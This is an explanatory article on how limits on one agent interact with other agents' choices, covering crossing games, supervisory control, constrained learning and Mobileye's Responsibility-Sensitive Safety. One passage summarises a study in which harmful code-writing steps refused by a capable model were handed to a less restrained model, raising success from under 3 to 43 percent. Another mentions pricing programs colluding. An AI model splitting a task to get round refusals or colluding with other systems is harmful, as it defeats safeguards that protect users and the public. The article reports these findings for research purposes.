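# Restricting one agent's actions when outcomes depend on other agents' choices

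## Why limiting one agent does not settle the outcome

An agent is anything that chooses among actions, such as a driver, a robot, a firm or a trading program. A restriction is any limit on the actions an agent may take. It can be fixed, such as a ban on entering a certain road, or it can depend on the situation, as when a factory robot may swing its arm only while nobody is within reach. People impose restrictions to get a certain result, but restricting one agent may not be enough, because the result usually also depends on other agents. The restriction does not bind them, and they may change what they do because of it.

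The problem arises whenever someone controls only one party to an encounter. A car maker can program its own cars but can't control its rivals' cars or cyclists. Control theory, game theory and mechanism design (the study of how to write rules for self-interested agents) offer different tools for the problem, and a small example can show what each does.

### Two vehicles at a crossing

Two vehicles reach a crossing at the same time. Each chooses whether to go or wait without seeing the other's choice. If both wait, each gets 0. If only one goes, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If both go, they crash and each gets −10.

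| | Second waits | Second goes |
|---|---|---|
| **First waits** | 0, 0 | 0, 2 |
| **First goes** | 2, 0 | −10, −10 |

The numbers are payoffs, which measure how good a result is for each vehicle. A pair of choices, such as (go, wait), is a joint action. Both payoffs and choices are listed with the first vehicle on the left. The joint action determines the payoffs, and neither vehicle chooses the joint action alone.

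An agent's best response is the action that serves it best, given what the others do. If the second vehicle waits, the first gets 2 by going and 0 by waiting, so its best response is to go. If the second goes, the first gets −10 by going and 0 by waiting, so its best response is to wait. The same holds with the roles swapped. A Nash equilibrium is a joint action in which every agent's action is a best response to the rest, so no agent can gain by changing its action alone. The equilibria here are (go, wait) and (wait, go). The other two joint actions are not equilibria, because either vehicle could gain 2 by going at (wait, wait) or 10 by waiting at (go, go).

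Those two equilibria are pure, meaning that each vehicle picks one action for certain. There is also a mixed equilibrium, in which both choose at random. If the second vehicle goes with probability *p*, the first vehicle's expected payoff is 2(1 − *p*) − 10*p*, or 2 − 12*p*, from going and 0 from waiting. The first vehicle is indifferent between the two actions only when these payoffs are equal, which happens at *p* = 1/6. The same calculation with the roles reversed shows that the first vehicle also goes with probability 1/6. They therefore crash 1 time in 36, both wait 25 times in 36, and exactly one crosses 10 times in 36. Each vehicle's average payoff is 0, the same as if it always waited.

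In that calculation, the first vehicle's payoffs determined the second vehicle's probability. Mixed equilibria generally work this way. In Rasmusen's (2005) game between a government and a pauper, for example, the pauper works 20 percent of the time because of the government's payoffs. The size of the stakes also affects the probabilities. The chapter *Correlated equilibrium* uses the same crossing with a prize of 1 and a crash at −100, and each driver goes with probability 1/101. Crashes are then rare but still happen in about one in ten thousand meetings.

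Agents can each follow an equilibrium strategy and still reach a bad outcome together. In a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, an equilibrium strategy guarantees a minimum payoff even if the opponent departs from the equilibrium. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that games with shared or partly shared interests lack this guarantee, because they often have many incompatible solutions. At the crossing, (go, wait) and (wait, go) are both equilibria. If the first vehicle plays its part in (go, wait) while the second plays its part in (wait, go), both go and they collide.

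### What a limit on the first vehicle achieves

Forbidding the first vehicle to go shrinks its permitted set, the actions left open to it, from {go, wait} to {wait}, which removes the bottom row of the table. A crash is then impossible, even if the second driver is drunk, malicious or unaware of the ban.

The ban does not determine whether traffic moves. Both (wait, wait) and (wait, go) remain possible, and which one occurs depends only on the second vehicle's action. A driver who knows about the ban and wants to cross will go, but one who does not know about it may wait out of caution. If the second vehicle has stalled or follows its own rule about giving way, both vehicles can stay stopped indefinitely.

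If the designer instead permits the first vehicle to go, and it does, the arrangement is safe only if the second vehicle waits, in which case traffic moves at once. The designer may have good reason to expect the second vehicle to wait, since waiting is its best response. But that depends on the second driver seeing what the first is about to do, and on a crash being as bad for the second driver as the table assumes.

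A permitted set guarantees a property if every action in the set, combined with every action the other agent could take, yields a joint action with that property. The set {wait} guarantees that there is no crash. But suppose the designer wants exactly one vehicle to cross, which is the result everybody would like. Then {wait} fails because the second vehicle might also wait, {go} fails because it might also go, and {go, wait} fails for both reasons. These are the only possible sets, so no restriction on the first vehicle alone can guarantee that result. The designer has to assume something about the second vehicle or limit it too, for instance through a contract, which is a set of promises, one per agent, that the other agents' restrictions may rely on.

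### Guarantees, responses and incentives

Control theorists work with the guarantee just defined. In their terms, a supervisor is a person or program that observes events and blocks some of an agent's actions. Uncontrollable events are those the supervisor cannot block, such as the second vehicle's move. According to *Supervisory Control for Behavior Composition* (2016), a specification is controllable if no uncontrollable event can push the system outside it. Once the first vehicle must wait, "no crash" meets this condition, but "somebody crosses" does not. Reniers and Cai note in *Supervisory Control Theory with Event Forcing* (2024) that the supervisor in the standard theory only enables or disables events. It can therefore stop one vehicle but cannot make another go.

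This approach is attractive because it doesn't require a theory of what the other agents want, but it makes the agent very cautious. A car that entered a junction only when no possible move by anyone else could cause a collision would spend most of its time waiting.

Game theorists assume that the second vehicle will respond with the action that serves it best, which leaves far fewer possible outcomes than considering every action it could take. Suppose the two vehicles were playing the mixed equilibrium before the ban, so that the second went one time in six. Once the second driver knows that the first must wait, going guarantees a payoff of 2, so the second vehicle goes every time. A planner who assumed that it would carry on as before would wrongly predict an idle crossing five times out of six.

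That response happens to help, but it would do harm if the planner had a different aim. If the planner had banned the first vehicle to keep traffic off the crossing, the average number of vehicles entering per meeting would have risen from 1/3 to 1. This is an extreme case of leakage, the part of a restriction's effect that other agents undo by changing their own behaviour. No guarantee-style analysis would have quantified this increase. The prediction is only as accurate as the payoffs in the table, though, and a designer rarely knows another agent's payoffs to within a factor of two.

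Mechanism designers take the way agents respond to payoffs as given and change the payoffs. Grossi, Gabbay and van der Torre, in *The Norm Implementation Problem in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, describe the field as designing the rules of the game so that self-interested agents reach the outcome the designer wants. If the designer charges the first vehicle 3 for going, its payoff falls from 2 to −1 at (go, wait) and from −10 to −13 at (go, go). Waiting is then better for the first vehicle whatever the second does, so the second vehicle's best response is to go, and (wait, go) is the only remaining equilibrium.

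A charge of 1 does much less. The first vehicle still gains 1 by going into an empty crossing, so both pure equilibria survive. In the mixed equilibrium, the first vehicle's expected payoff from going is now 1 − 12*p*, so *p*, the second vehicle's probability of going, falls to 1/12. The first vehicle, which pays the charge, still goes 1 time in 6. Crashes halve, to 1 in 72, because the vehicle that pays nothing goes less often. Real drivers may well not behave like this, but the example is a reason not to assume that a charge acts mainly on whoever pays it.

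### Blocking and sanctioning

The ban and the charge of 3 lead to the same equilibrium, but the ban makes an action impossible, while the charge leaves it possible and penalizes it. Grossi and colleagues call these methods regimentation and enforcement, and treat both as changes to a game drawn as a tree of moves. In their example, an agent gets 1 by breaking a rule and 0 by keeping it. Regimentation removes the branch that leads to the violation. Enforcement keeps the branch but makes it irrational to take, for instance by reducing the payoff from 1 to below 0.

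A block and a charge lead to different results when something unexpected happens. If the first vehicle's software fails, a block that works independently of that software still prevents the crash, whereas a charge only bills the vehicle afterwards. If instead the first vehicle is an ambulance, for which crossing is worth 20, and the second has stalled, the ambulance under the ban waits at an empty crossing. Under the charge it crosses and comes out 17 ahead, which is presumably what the designer would have wanted. Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, give the example of a driverless taxi that speeds through a 50 km/h zone, in one version to save time and in another because the passenger is having a medical emergency. A fine can be enforced in the first version and waived in the second, but a speed limiter treats both the same way. They argue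 that people can write constraints that fit every situation exactly only in small, controlled environments.

Grossi and colleagues likewise write that regimentation is commonly thought to make a system more predictable but somewhat less flexible and efficient. They add that some rules cannot be regimented. A library, for example, cannot physically compel borrowers to return books within two weeks. They also describe a middle course, letting the action happen and undoing it if it turns out badly. To enforce a rule against throwing a six, a designer can forbid dice altogether, or allow throws and cancel the sixes. Databases take the second approach when they roll back a conflicting update. A collision cannot be undone, so this approach does not help at the crossing.

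Sanctions also have practical problems. The taxi driver who speeds to save time assumes that nobody is watching or that the fine is worth paying, so the designer needs a way to detect violations as well as punish them. Drivers will ignore a sanction that is too small, but Grossi and colleagues mention that one that is too large can also fail, because an agent that has already incurred the worst available punishment faces nothing worse for offending again.

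A sanction that leaves one agent useful freedom can take some certainty away from the others. If a ban on the first driver works, the second, unrestricted driver can enter the crossing without knowing anything about the first, but under a charge the second driver is safe only if the charge actually deters the first. Suppose the first driver is driving an ambulance, and a charge of 3 is too small to deter them. They enter the crossing expecting the second driver to give way, while the second driver expects the charge to keep the ambulance out, so both enter.

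### Where the question arises for AI agents

Software that acts on its owner's behalf increasingly interacts with other software doing the same. In a Cooperative AI Foundation report, Hammond and colleagues divide what can go wrong into three categories: miscoordination, where agents with the same goal fail to work together; conflict, where agents with different goals fail to cooperate; and collusion, where agents cooperate when they should not, as when pricing programs keep prices high. They place two self-driving cars on one road close to miscoordination, because both cars would lose far more in a collision than either could gain by getting slightly ahead.

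They also ran an experiment that resembles the crossing game. They trained one copy of GPT-3.5, an older language model, on American driving rules, under which cars pull to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian conventions, under which cars pull to the left. A separate model described road scenes to both copies, and each chose an action. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations (77.5 percent), compared with 2 of 40 for copies without this training. The result shows that two rules that each work on their own roads can fail when combined. It doesn't estimate how often real cars would fail, because the experimenters picked conventions that clash.

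Limits on one system can also fail because another system can do the steps it refuses. Hammond and colleagues recount a study by Jones and others that paired a capable model, which refused harmful requests, with a weaker model that had fewer restraints. Single models succeeded less than 3 percent of the time when asked to produce code with security holes. When the experimenters split the job and gave the objectionable steps to the weaker model, 43 percent of attempts succeeded.

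Hammond and colleagues argue that capable agents can together produce disastrous results even if each is aligned with its own user, however similar their goals are. A designer or regulator also cannot always extend a restriction to everyone involved. Hammond and colleagues note that open-source agents may be hard to govern or curtail after release, and that the developers, users and infrastructure are spread across many jurisdictions.

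## Decide what to guarantee and what to assume about the others

No limit on the first vehicle alone can ensure that exactly one vehicle crosses, so the designer has to choose which guarantee to aim for and what to assume about the second vehicle. The table lists five guarantees against a crash at a crossing that now has a traffic light, roughly from strongest to weakest.

| Guarantee | Assumption about the second vehicle | Rule for the first vehicle |
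|---|---|---|
| No crash, whatever the second vehicle does | None | Always wait |
| No crash if the second vehicle keeps within stated bounds | It stops at red lights | Go only on green |
| A crash in fewer than 1 meeting in 1,000 | Fewer than 1 in 1,000 such vehicles run a red light | Go only on green |
| No crash at equilibrium | It knows the payoffs and plays its best response | Pay a charge of 3 for going |
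| The first vehicle does not cause a crash | None, but the second vehicle may cause one | Go only on green |

The first vehicle goes only on green in all three cases, so what the designer can guarantee depends only on what they assume about the other vehicles.

The order is rough. If one driver in fifty runs red lights, a guarantee that assumes they all stop is true but nearly useless, and passengers would learn more from a measured crash rate. But that rate can change with the restricted agent's own behaviour, because other drivers react to it. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, point out that a simulator can predict accidents correctly for one driving program and still fail for its successor. The new program might very occasionally do something odd that confuses human drivers, and the simulator might not model their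 confusion.

### What one agent can enforce alone

Alternating-time temporal logic is a notation for the strongest kind of guarantee. Rajeev Alur, Thomas Henzinger and Orna Kupferman devised it in the 1990s. A formula starts with a group of agents in double angle brackets. It is true if those agents have a strategy that makes the rest of the formula true whatever everyone else does. A strategy is a plan that picks an action in every situation. G stands for "always", F for "eventually" and U for "until".

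Suppose the first vehicle can try again every second, and the other road never runs out of traffic. Treating that traffic as one agent, the designer can write:

- ⟨⟨first⟩⟩ G *no crash*. This is true, because the first vehicle can wait for ever.
- ⟨⟨first⟩⟩ F *enter*. This is true, because it can simply drive in.
- ⟨⟨first⟩⟩ (*no crash* U *crossed*). This is false, because the other road may send a vehicle every second.
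- ⟨⟨first, other road⟩⟩ (*no crash* U *crossed*). This is true, because the two can take turns.

The first vehicle can't get across safely, because avoiding a crash and entering require different strategies. A designer who checked only the first two formulas might wrongly conclude that it can. The designer has to put all the goals that must be achieved together behind a single pair of brackets.

Even when a formula is false, the others may be unable to prevent the result. In the original single meeting, the first vehicle cannot enforce "exactly one crosses", but the second cannot prevent it, because the first can go if the second waits and wait if the second goes.

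The designer adds an assumption by deleting actions from the model. For example, if the lights change regularly and the other road's traffic always stops on red, the formula about crossing safely becomes true for the first vehicle alone. Motives play no part in the logic, so a formula counts as false even if the only action that would break it is suicidal.

### Limits on average cost

Designers of learning systems often limit a cost on average instead of forbidding an event. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn reward, and forms a policy, a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every situation. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) describes the usual way to add safety, which is to give the policy an expected total cost as well as an expected total reward and require the cost to stay below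 a threshold.

In a fixed environment, a single agent's policy determines the expected cost, but when there are other agents, their policies matter too. Suppose that at the crossing a crash has a cost of 1, any other outcome has a cost of 0, and the designer limits the expected cost to 0.01 per meeting. If the first vehicle goes with probability *q* and the second with probability *p*, the expected cost is *pq*. The designer has watched the second vehicle go one time in six, as in the mixed equilibrium, and so programs the first to go 6 percent of the time, which should make the expected cost exactly 0.01.

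Once the second driver notices, going is worth 2 × 0.94 − 10 × 0.06, or 1.28, while waiting is still worth 0. The second vehicle therefore goes every time, and the expected cost is 0.06. That is six times the limit and more than double the 1 in 36 from before the restriction, even though the first vehicle has followed its program exactly. To meet the limit whatever the second vehicle does, the first may go at most 1 percent of the time.

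Constrained Markov games are the general model of this situation. *Constrained Markov Games* (Altman and Shwartz, 2000) introduced equilibria for them, and *Provably Learning Nash Policies in Constrained Markov Potential Games* (2023) gives collision avoidance at an intersection as an example of a constraint. *Independent Learning in Constrained Markov Potential Games* (Jordan, Barakat and He, 2024) uses a definition in which each agent may choose only policies that keep the expected cost within the limit, given everyone else's policies. A constrained Nash equilibrium is a combination of policies that meets the limit and in which no agent can gain by switching to another policy that also meets it.

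That definition doesn't determine how much each agent must hold back. Suppose two factories share a limit of 10 units of pollution, and each unit is profitable to whichever factory emits it. Splits of 9 and 1 and of 1 and 9 are both constrained equilibria, since either factory would lose profit by emitting less and neither may emit more. If one factory emits 12 units regardless, the total exceeds the limit even if the other closes.

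Learning is also harder with several agents. For a single agent, a designer can penalize the cost and adjust the penalty until the agent just meets the limit. Jordan and colleagues explain that this method loses its guarantee with several agents, because the limit applies to their policies jointly and each agent's surroundings keep changing as the others learn. In an earlier method, agents took turns learning while the others kept their policies fixed. Jordan and colleagues let all agents learn at once and prove that the agents approach a constrained equilibrium. Their proof covers potential games, in which a single function tracks what any agent gains by changing its policy. It also requires all agents to share the same cost and some technical conditions to hold.

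A limit on average cost also permits rare disasters, since an average of 1 unit a day allows 99 clean days followed by a spill of 100 units. McMahan and Zhu (2023), in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, study a stricter rule under which the agent never exceeds its budget, and *Anytime-Constrained Equilibria in Polynomial Time* extends the idea to games. But if the cost depends on the joint action, another agent can still use up the budget.

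### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at the driver-assistance company Mobileye built Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a guarantee for self-driving cars that combines stated bounds with the idea of not causing an accident.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues begin by ruling out absolute safety, which means acting so that no accident can ever follow. A car in the middle lane of a busy highway has vehicles in front, behind and on both sides. If those vehicles close in, it cannot prevent a collision. The car could avoid that position only by staying off every highway with more than two lanes, which the researchers equate with never leaving the parking lot.

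They also considered statistical evidence insufficient on its own. They wanted a rate of one fatality per billion hours of driving, a thousandth of their figure for human drivers. They calculated that demonstrating this on the road would take about 30 billion miles, and that the testing would have to start over after every software change.

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a safety model for self-driving cars, draws on the duty of care in tort law, which requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. Human drivers assume that other drivers may behave badly, but only within reason. RSS expresses that assumption in numbers for five common-sense rules: keep far enough behind the car in front, don't cut in recklessly, don't insist on right of way, take care where the view is limited, and avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another.

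### The safe distance

The rule for following another car is the simplest to work through. Let *v* be the speed of the rear car and *w* the speed of the front car. The rear car takes time *t* to respond, may accelerate at up to *a* during that time, and then brakes at a rate of at least *b*. It assumes that the front car brakes no harder than *B*. The safe distance is

*d* = *vt* + ½*at*² + (*v* + *at*)²/(2*b*) − *w*²/(2*B*),

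or zero if this comes out negative.

In one example, both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h). The rear car takes 0.5 seconds to respond, may accelerate at 2 m/s² during that time, and then brakes at 4 m/s². The front car is assumed to brake at 8 m/s². The first term is the 10 metres the rear car covers before it responds. The second is the extra 0.25 metres it covers if it is accelerating, which brings it to 21 m/s. The third is the 55.1 metres it then needs to stop. The last term subtracts the 25 metres the front car travels while stopping, which leaves 40.4 metres.

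Changing only the assumption about the front car gives the following gaps. The last column shows how many five-metre cars one lane carries per hour at each gap.

| Hardest braking assumed of the front car | Safe gap | Cars per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 6 m/s² | 32.0 m | 1,940 |
| 8 m/s² | 40.4 m | 1,590 |
| No limit | 65.4 m | 1,020 |

If the designer assumes no limit on the front car's braking, the rear car has to treat it as a stationary object, and the lane carries over a third less traffic than with an assumed limit of 8 m/s². But if the designer assumes a limit of 6 m/s² and the front car brakes at 8 m/s², a rear car that brakes no harder than the rule requires hits it at about 8 m/s.

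Raising the rear car's braking from 4 to 6 would save more, cutting the distance from 40.4 metres to 22.0. Passengers may not like braking that hard, since Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, describes this rate, *b*, as the hardest comfortable braking. The designer can at least test the rear car's brakes, but not those of whichever car is in front. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore want regulators to set these values, so that everybody knows what they may assume.

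### The proper response and the proof

The situation is dangerous when the gap is shorter than the safe distance, and the rear car must then make what RSS calls the proper response. During the response time, it may do anything except accelerate harder than *a*. After that, it must brake at *b* or more until the gap is safe again. If it stops before then, it must stay stopped until the gap is safe.

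The proof that the rear car never hits the front one is an induction over stretches of time:

1. The rear car sets off only when the gap is safe.
2. From any safe moment, either the gap stays safe for ever or there is a first moment when it becomes too short. A collision can't come before that moment, because the gap has to pass through the unsafe range first.
3. At that moment the gap is exactly the safe distance, which is enough for the rear car to stop even if the front car brakes at *B* throughout. The proper response therefore ends with a safe gap or a standstill, without a collision.
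4. If the gap is safe again, the argument restarts from step 2. If the rear car is standing still, it restarts when the car next sets off.

The proof holds only if the front car never reverses and never brakes harder than *B*. Otherwise, there may be a crash.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues extend the method to sideways movement. Two cars can collide only if they are too close both along the road and across it, so each car responds in whichever direction became unsafe last. They prove that if every car complies, there are no collisions on a multi-lane road whose lanes all follow the same course. The rules also bind the front car, which must not brake harder than *B* while another car is too close behind. Hasuo therefore describes them as contracts between drivers.

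Under these duties, each nearby vehicle sets only an upper limit on a car's acceleration, so the car can satisfy all the limits by obeying the lowest. If the rules also required a car to speed up when another vehicle approached fast from behind, it might have to accelerate for one vehicle and brake for another at the same time. The designers would then have to consider all the vehicles together, which takes far more computation and a different proof.

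When another driver breaks the rules, a compliant car must still swerve or brake if it can prevent the crash without breaking its own duties to everyone else. The car is only required to try, and in the middle of a crowded highway it may be unable to prevent the crash.

### Where the assumptions fail

Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, found that the formula misses some collisions midway through braking. Intel, which then owned Mobileye, supported the project. Suppose the rear car brakes at 8 m/s² and the front car at 4, with the other numbers as before. The formula gives a safe distance of zero because the rear car needs less road to stop. But the rear car gains 0.75 metres on the front car during the response time and another 1.1 metres before their speeds are equal, so it needs a gap of about 1.9 metres. The original proof rules this out by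 assuming that the rear car brakes more gently than the front one. Koopman and colleagues add a second formula to cover this case.

Road conditions are a bigger problem. Braking depends on tyres, slope, bends, ice and wear, and two cars on the same road may not have the same grip. Koopman and colleagues calculated gaps for two cars at 25 m/s under different assumptions about braking. The gaps ranged from 1.4 metres, when the rear car has excellent brakes and the front car poor ones, to 727 metres, when the rear car is on ice and the front car can stop almost at once. No manufacturer could sell a car that always kept the larger distance. No realistic distance would help if a boulder fell on the front car, or if that car swerved aside to reveal a much slower one.

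Their remedy is to divide driving conditions into many narrow sets, such as flat dry road or hills with patches of ice, and prove safety separately within each. The car then has to judge which set it is in, and it can't be certain. This seems the right way to divide the problem, but the overall guarantee is no stronger than the probability that the car has judged correctly.

Liability gives manufacturers a reason to favour generous assumptions about other drivers. Hasuo accepts that RSS won't end accidents, because human drivers will not all comply, but argues that it can be used to identify who was at fault. On this view, a car that followed the principles is not responsible for a crash, which helps manufacturers who fear open-ended claims. Each generous assumption reduces their liability further, which is probably the best argument for having someone else choose the numbers used in those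 assumptions.

### Formal checks and a standard

*Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) objects that nobody could derive the consequences of the RSS rules, because Mobileye expressed them in equations of motion without stating them in a logic. It supplies a version in deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission.

Strauss and Mitsch (2023), in *Slow Down, Move Over*, checked the distance rules with KeYmaera X, a program for proving facts about systems that combine computer decisions with physical motion. Their proof for cars travelling in the same direction relies on the condition that the point where the rear car could stop is never beyond the point where the front car could stop. They also generated monitors that compare a car's actual movements with the model. The monitors matter because the proof doesn't apply to a car that violates the model's assumptions. The safety result covers movement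 along the lane but not across it.

*Formal Verification of Intersection Safety for Automated Driving* (2023) presents what it describes as the first formal framework for proving safety at junctions, and reports that a rule derived with it was safe in experiments without being too cautious. The paper separates a conditional result, that the vehicle is safe if other drivers behave responsibly, from the assumption that they will. The conditional result can be proved mathematically, but the paper acknowledges that the assumption may be false.

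Engineers have since tried to agree on which assumptions to build into a car. A working group of the engineering standards body IEEE published the standard IEEE 2846 in April 2022. For a set of traffic scenarios, it lists the minimum assumptions about other road users' reasonably foreseeable behaviour that developers of automated driving systems must consider. A slide in IEEE's *Overview of P2846* (2022) illustrates the difficulty with a pedestrian beside the road. A driver could allow for a sudden sideways leap into traffic, or only for what experience suggests the pedestrian might do. Koopman and colleagues similarly note that a driver who expected a child to run out from behind every parked car would never get anywhere, but that a ball rolling into the road is a good reason to slow down.

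The standard does not cover errors in perception and prediction, and according to its published scope, it does not guarantee that the whole system is safe. The working group later wrote a guide, IEEE 3321, on how to decide which assumptions apply to a scene and what numerical values to give them.

### An unusual road

Ordinary assumptions about traffic also do not fit some situations on real roads. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reports that three driverless Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on Route 101 on 5 November. ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026) reports that, the same month, another Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles attempting to block Interstate 280.

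On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles ordered Waymo off the state's freeways until it could show that its cars detect and respond safely to construction zones and emergency vehicles. Waymo had already paused freeway rides in several cities in May to improve how its cars handle construction zones. The department said the Route 101 incident happened despite earlier restrictions and corrections.

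These incidents show why it matters which result a designer chooses to guarantee. Waymo pointed out that nobody was hurt and there were no collisions, so a guarantee of "no collision" held every time. The department still acted, because the cars had put construction workers and equipment at risk. The incidents are not evidence about RSS, because RSS is Mobileye's model.

### Whose outcomes count

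A designer can include such people by adding their prospects to the restricted agent's objective. Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2022), in *Be Considerate*, did this with agents in simple simulated worlds. When the learning agent finishes its task, it receives its own reward plus a term for how well others will be able to do in the situation it leaves behind. Weights called caring coefficients set how much each part counts.

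In a simulated kitchen, an agent that considered only its own reward left the fridge open and spoiled the next cook's ingredients. A second version, which considered tasks it might later want to do itself, closed the fridge. But when the next cook had a peanut allergy, the second version cleaned the kitchen without disinfecting it, which was enough for an agent without allergies. Only a version that considered the next cook's prospects also disinfected the kitchen.

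The designer still has to decide how to combine different people's interests. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues had an agent play with a doll and then leave it for five others, who would enter from different places. When they rewarded the average outcome across all six, the agent left the doll near the majority. When they rewarded the worst-off agent's outcome, it chose the spot that minimized the longest walk. When they penalized only harm compared with the starting position, the agent returned the doll to where it had found it, because leaving it anywhere else would have inconvenienced someone.

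The weights placed on other agents' rewards matter as much. In another experiment, the shortest path to an exit crossed one agent's garden. The learning agent walked through the garden when it placed no weight on the gardener, and went around when it placed a little. With a large weight, it built a fence, which considerably reduced its own reward and forced a third agent to take the longer route too. In a separate test, raising the weight on a second agent beyond a certain point lowered the pair's average reward, because the first agent worked hard for a small benefit to the other.

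Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge that an agent with wrong beliefs about what others value may harm them, and that different people's rewards may not be on the same scale. A designer could also set a weight so that the agent deliberately makes someone worse off. In their experiments, the others follow fixed policies and act only after the learning agent has finished, whereas a real flatmate might well stop cleaning after finding that the robot always cleaned up.

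## Compute which actions one agent may take in a step-by-step model

Once a designer has chosen a guarantee and decided what to assume about the other agents, a computer can often work out which actions to allow. It needs a model in which the situation changes in distinct steps, such as a train entering a stretch of track. Continuous motion requires other methods. The computer starts from the outcomes the designer wants to rule out and works backwards, removing every situation from which the other agents could cause one of them.

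Control engineers developed the theory in the 1980s. Ramadge and Wonham (1987), in *Supervisory Control of a Class of Discrete Event Processes*, showed that one can determine whether a suitable supervisor exists by finding the largest set of acceptable behaviours that a supervisor can enforce. Wonham, Cai and Rudie (2018), in *Supervisory control of discrete-event systems*, recall a journal reviewer who wrote that finite automata, the state-by-state models the theory is based on, "have no place in control engineering". The third journal to receive the paper accepted it.

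### What a supervisor can enforce

The plant is the unrestricted system, with a set of states and events that move it from one state to another. The specification is the behaviour that the designer will accept. The designer also sorts the events into controllable ones, which the supervisor can block, and uncontrollable ones, which it cannot. Uncontrollable events need not be other agents' moves; *The Control of Discrete Event Systems* (Ramadge and Wonham, 1989) gives machine breakdowns and lost data packets as examples. The calculation is the same whether an event comes from another agent's decision or a mechanical fault.

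Let *L* be all the sequences of events that the plant can produce, and *K* the sequences that the designer accepts. *K̄* contains every beginning of a sequence in *K*, including the complete sequences, and Σᵤ contains the uncontrollable events. The specification is controllable if

*K̄*Σᵤ ∩ *L* ⊆ *K̄*.

In words, whenever an uncontrollable event can follow an acceptable beginning, the longer sequence must be an acceptable beginning too.

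If a specification fails this test, the designer can use the largest part of it that passes. There is always exactly one such part, though it may be empty. If two sets of sequences pass, so does their union, because any beginning in the union comes from one of the two sets, and an uncontrollable event cannot lead outside that set. The union of all passing sets within the specification is therefore the largest part that passes. The supervisor that enforces it is the least restrictive, meaning that it blocks an event only where every supervisor that meets the specification would have to block it.

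A supervisor that stopped everything would satisfy many safety rules, so the theory also requires that the system can still finish its task. The designer marks the states that count as finished, and some path must lead to a marked state from every state the supervised system can reach. *Supervisory control synthesis for multilevel DES with local buses* (2025) gives a supervisor three objectives: safety, controllability and this property, which engineers call nonblocking. When other agents are involved, nonblocking doesn't guarantee that the task will be finished, because the path may depend on their moves. A train waiting for another to leave the track counts as unblocked as long as the other train could leave, even if it never does.

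### Two trains and one section of track

Train A is either outside or inside a section of single track. Train B always cycles from far away to near the section, then inside it, then far away again. The trains move one at a time. The supervisor can block A's entry but no other move, and the designer forbids both trains from being inside at once.

The backward computation goes as follows:

1. Remove the state in which both trains are inside.
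2. If A is inside and B is near, B can enter, and the supervisor can't block it. Remove this state.
3. If A is inside and B is far, B can come near, which leads to the state just removed. Remove this one too.
4. In the other three states A is outside, and no move by B leads to a removed state. Stop.

| | B far | B near | B inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A outside** | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| **A inside** | Removed in step 3 | Removed in step 2 | Forbidden |

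A's entry always leads from the top row to the bottom one, so the supervisor must block it every time. Nothing in the model forces A to leave the section before B arrives, though it might.

The same failure appears in the controllability condition. "A enters, B comes near" is an acceptable beginning because nothing has gone wrong yet, but the uncontrollable event "B enters" then makes it unacceptable.

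Wonham and Ramadge, in *On the Supremal Controllable Sublanguage of a Given Language*, describe the result of such a computation as a fixed point, meaning that another round of removals would change nothing. If the plant has *m* states and the model of the specification has *n*, the process finishes within *mn* rounds. When the designer also requires progress, each round removes the states from which no path leads to a finished task. If the task is for A to get through the section but the supervisor has blocked A's entry, no such path exists, so the computer removes every state and returns nothing.

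Ramadge and Wonham put a cat and a mouse in a five-room maze with one-way doors, each usable by only one of the animals. A supervisor can close every door but one. The animals must never share a room, and they must always be able to return to their starting rooms. There are 25 combinations of rooms, but the least restrictive rule is short. If the cat leaves its starting room first, the supervisor shuts the mouse in its room, and the cat may roam the rest of the maze. If the mouse leaves first, the supervisor shuts the cat in its room, and the mouse may use only the rooms from which it can return.

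### What to change when the answer is "never"

If the permitted set is empty, or never lets the agent do its job, the designer has assumed too little about the other agents or controls too few events. The removed states show where the problem is. In this case, B can move from far to near and then inside while A is on the track, so the designer has to rule out at least one of those moves.

| Change to the model | Usable states | When A may enter | A crash is still possible if |
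|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 of 6 | Never | The block on A fails |
| A signal can stop B at the section | 5 of 6 | B is far or near | A signal fails |
| A signal can stop B only while it is far | 4 of 6 | B is far | A signal fails |
| B promises to wait while A is inside | 5 of 6 | B is far or near | B breaks the promise |
| A clears the section before B can arrive | 5 of 6 | B is far, or has only just come near | A breaks down inside |

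A signal at the section makes B's entry controllable. The computer then removes only the state with both trains inside, and the supervisor holds each train back while the other is in the section. If the signal is further up the line, nothing can stop B once it is near, so A has to stay out from then on.

If B promises not to enter while A is inside, the designer deletes that move from the model, which leaves the same five usable states. The calculation is the same for both remedies, but a signal that applies the brakes also stops a driver who has forgotten the promise. The designer should delete a move only if there is some reason to believe that B won't make it, not simply because the answer is then more convenient.

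The last remedy needs times as well as events. Suppose A always clears the section within two minutes, and B takes at least three minutes to arrive after coming near. A can then safely enter while B is far, even if B comes near a moment later, and also during the first minute after B comes near. Wonham and colleagues describe a version of the theory in which each tick of a clock is an event and every other event has an earliest and a latest time. Supervisors in this version can also make certain events happen before the next tick, whereas standard supervisors can only block events.

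### Shields for learning agents

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, use a shield to stop a reinforcement learner from taking dangerous actions. They compute the shield by solving a game between the agent and its environment. In each round, the environment determines what the agent observes, and the agent then picks an action. The agent loses if the game ever reaches an unsafe state. The winning region is the set of states from which the agent can stay out of unsafe states forever, whatever the environment does. The shield permits every action that is certain to keep the game in this region.

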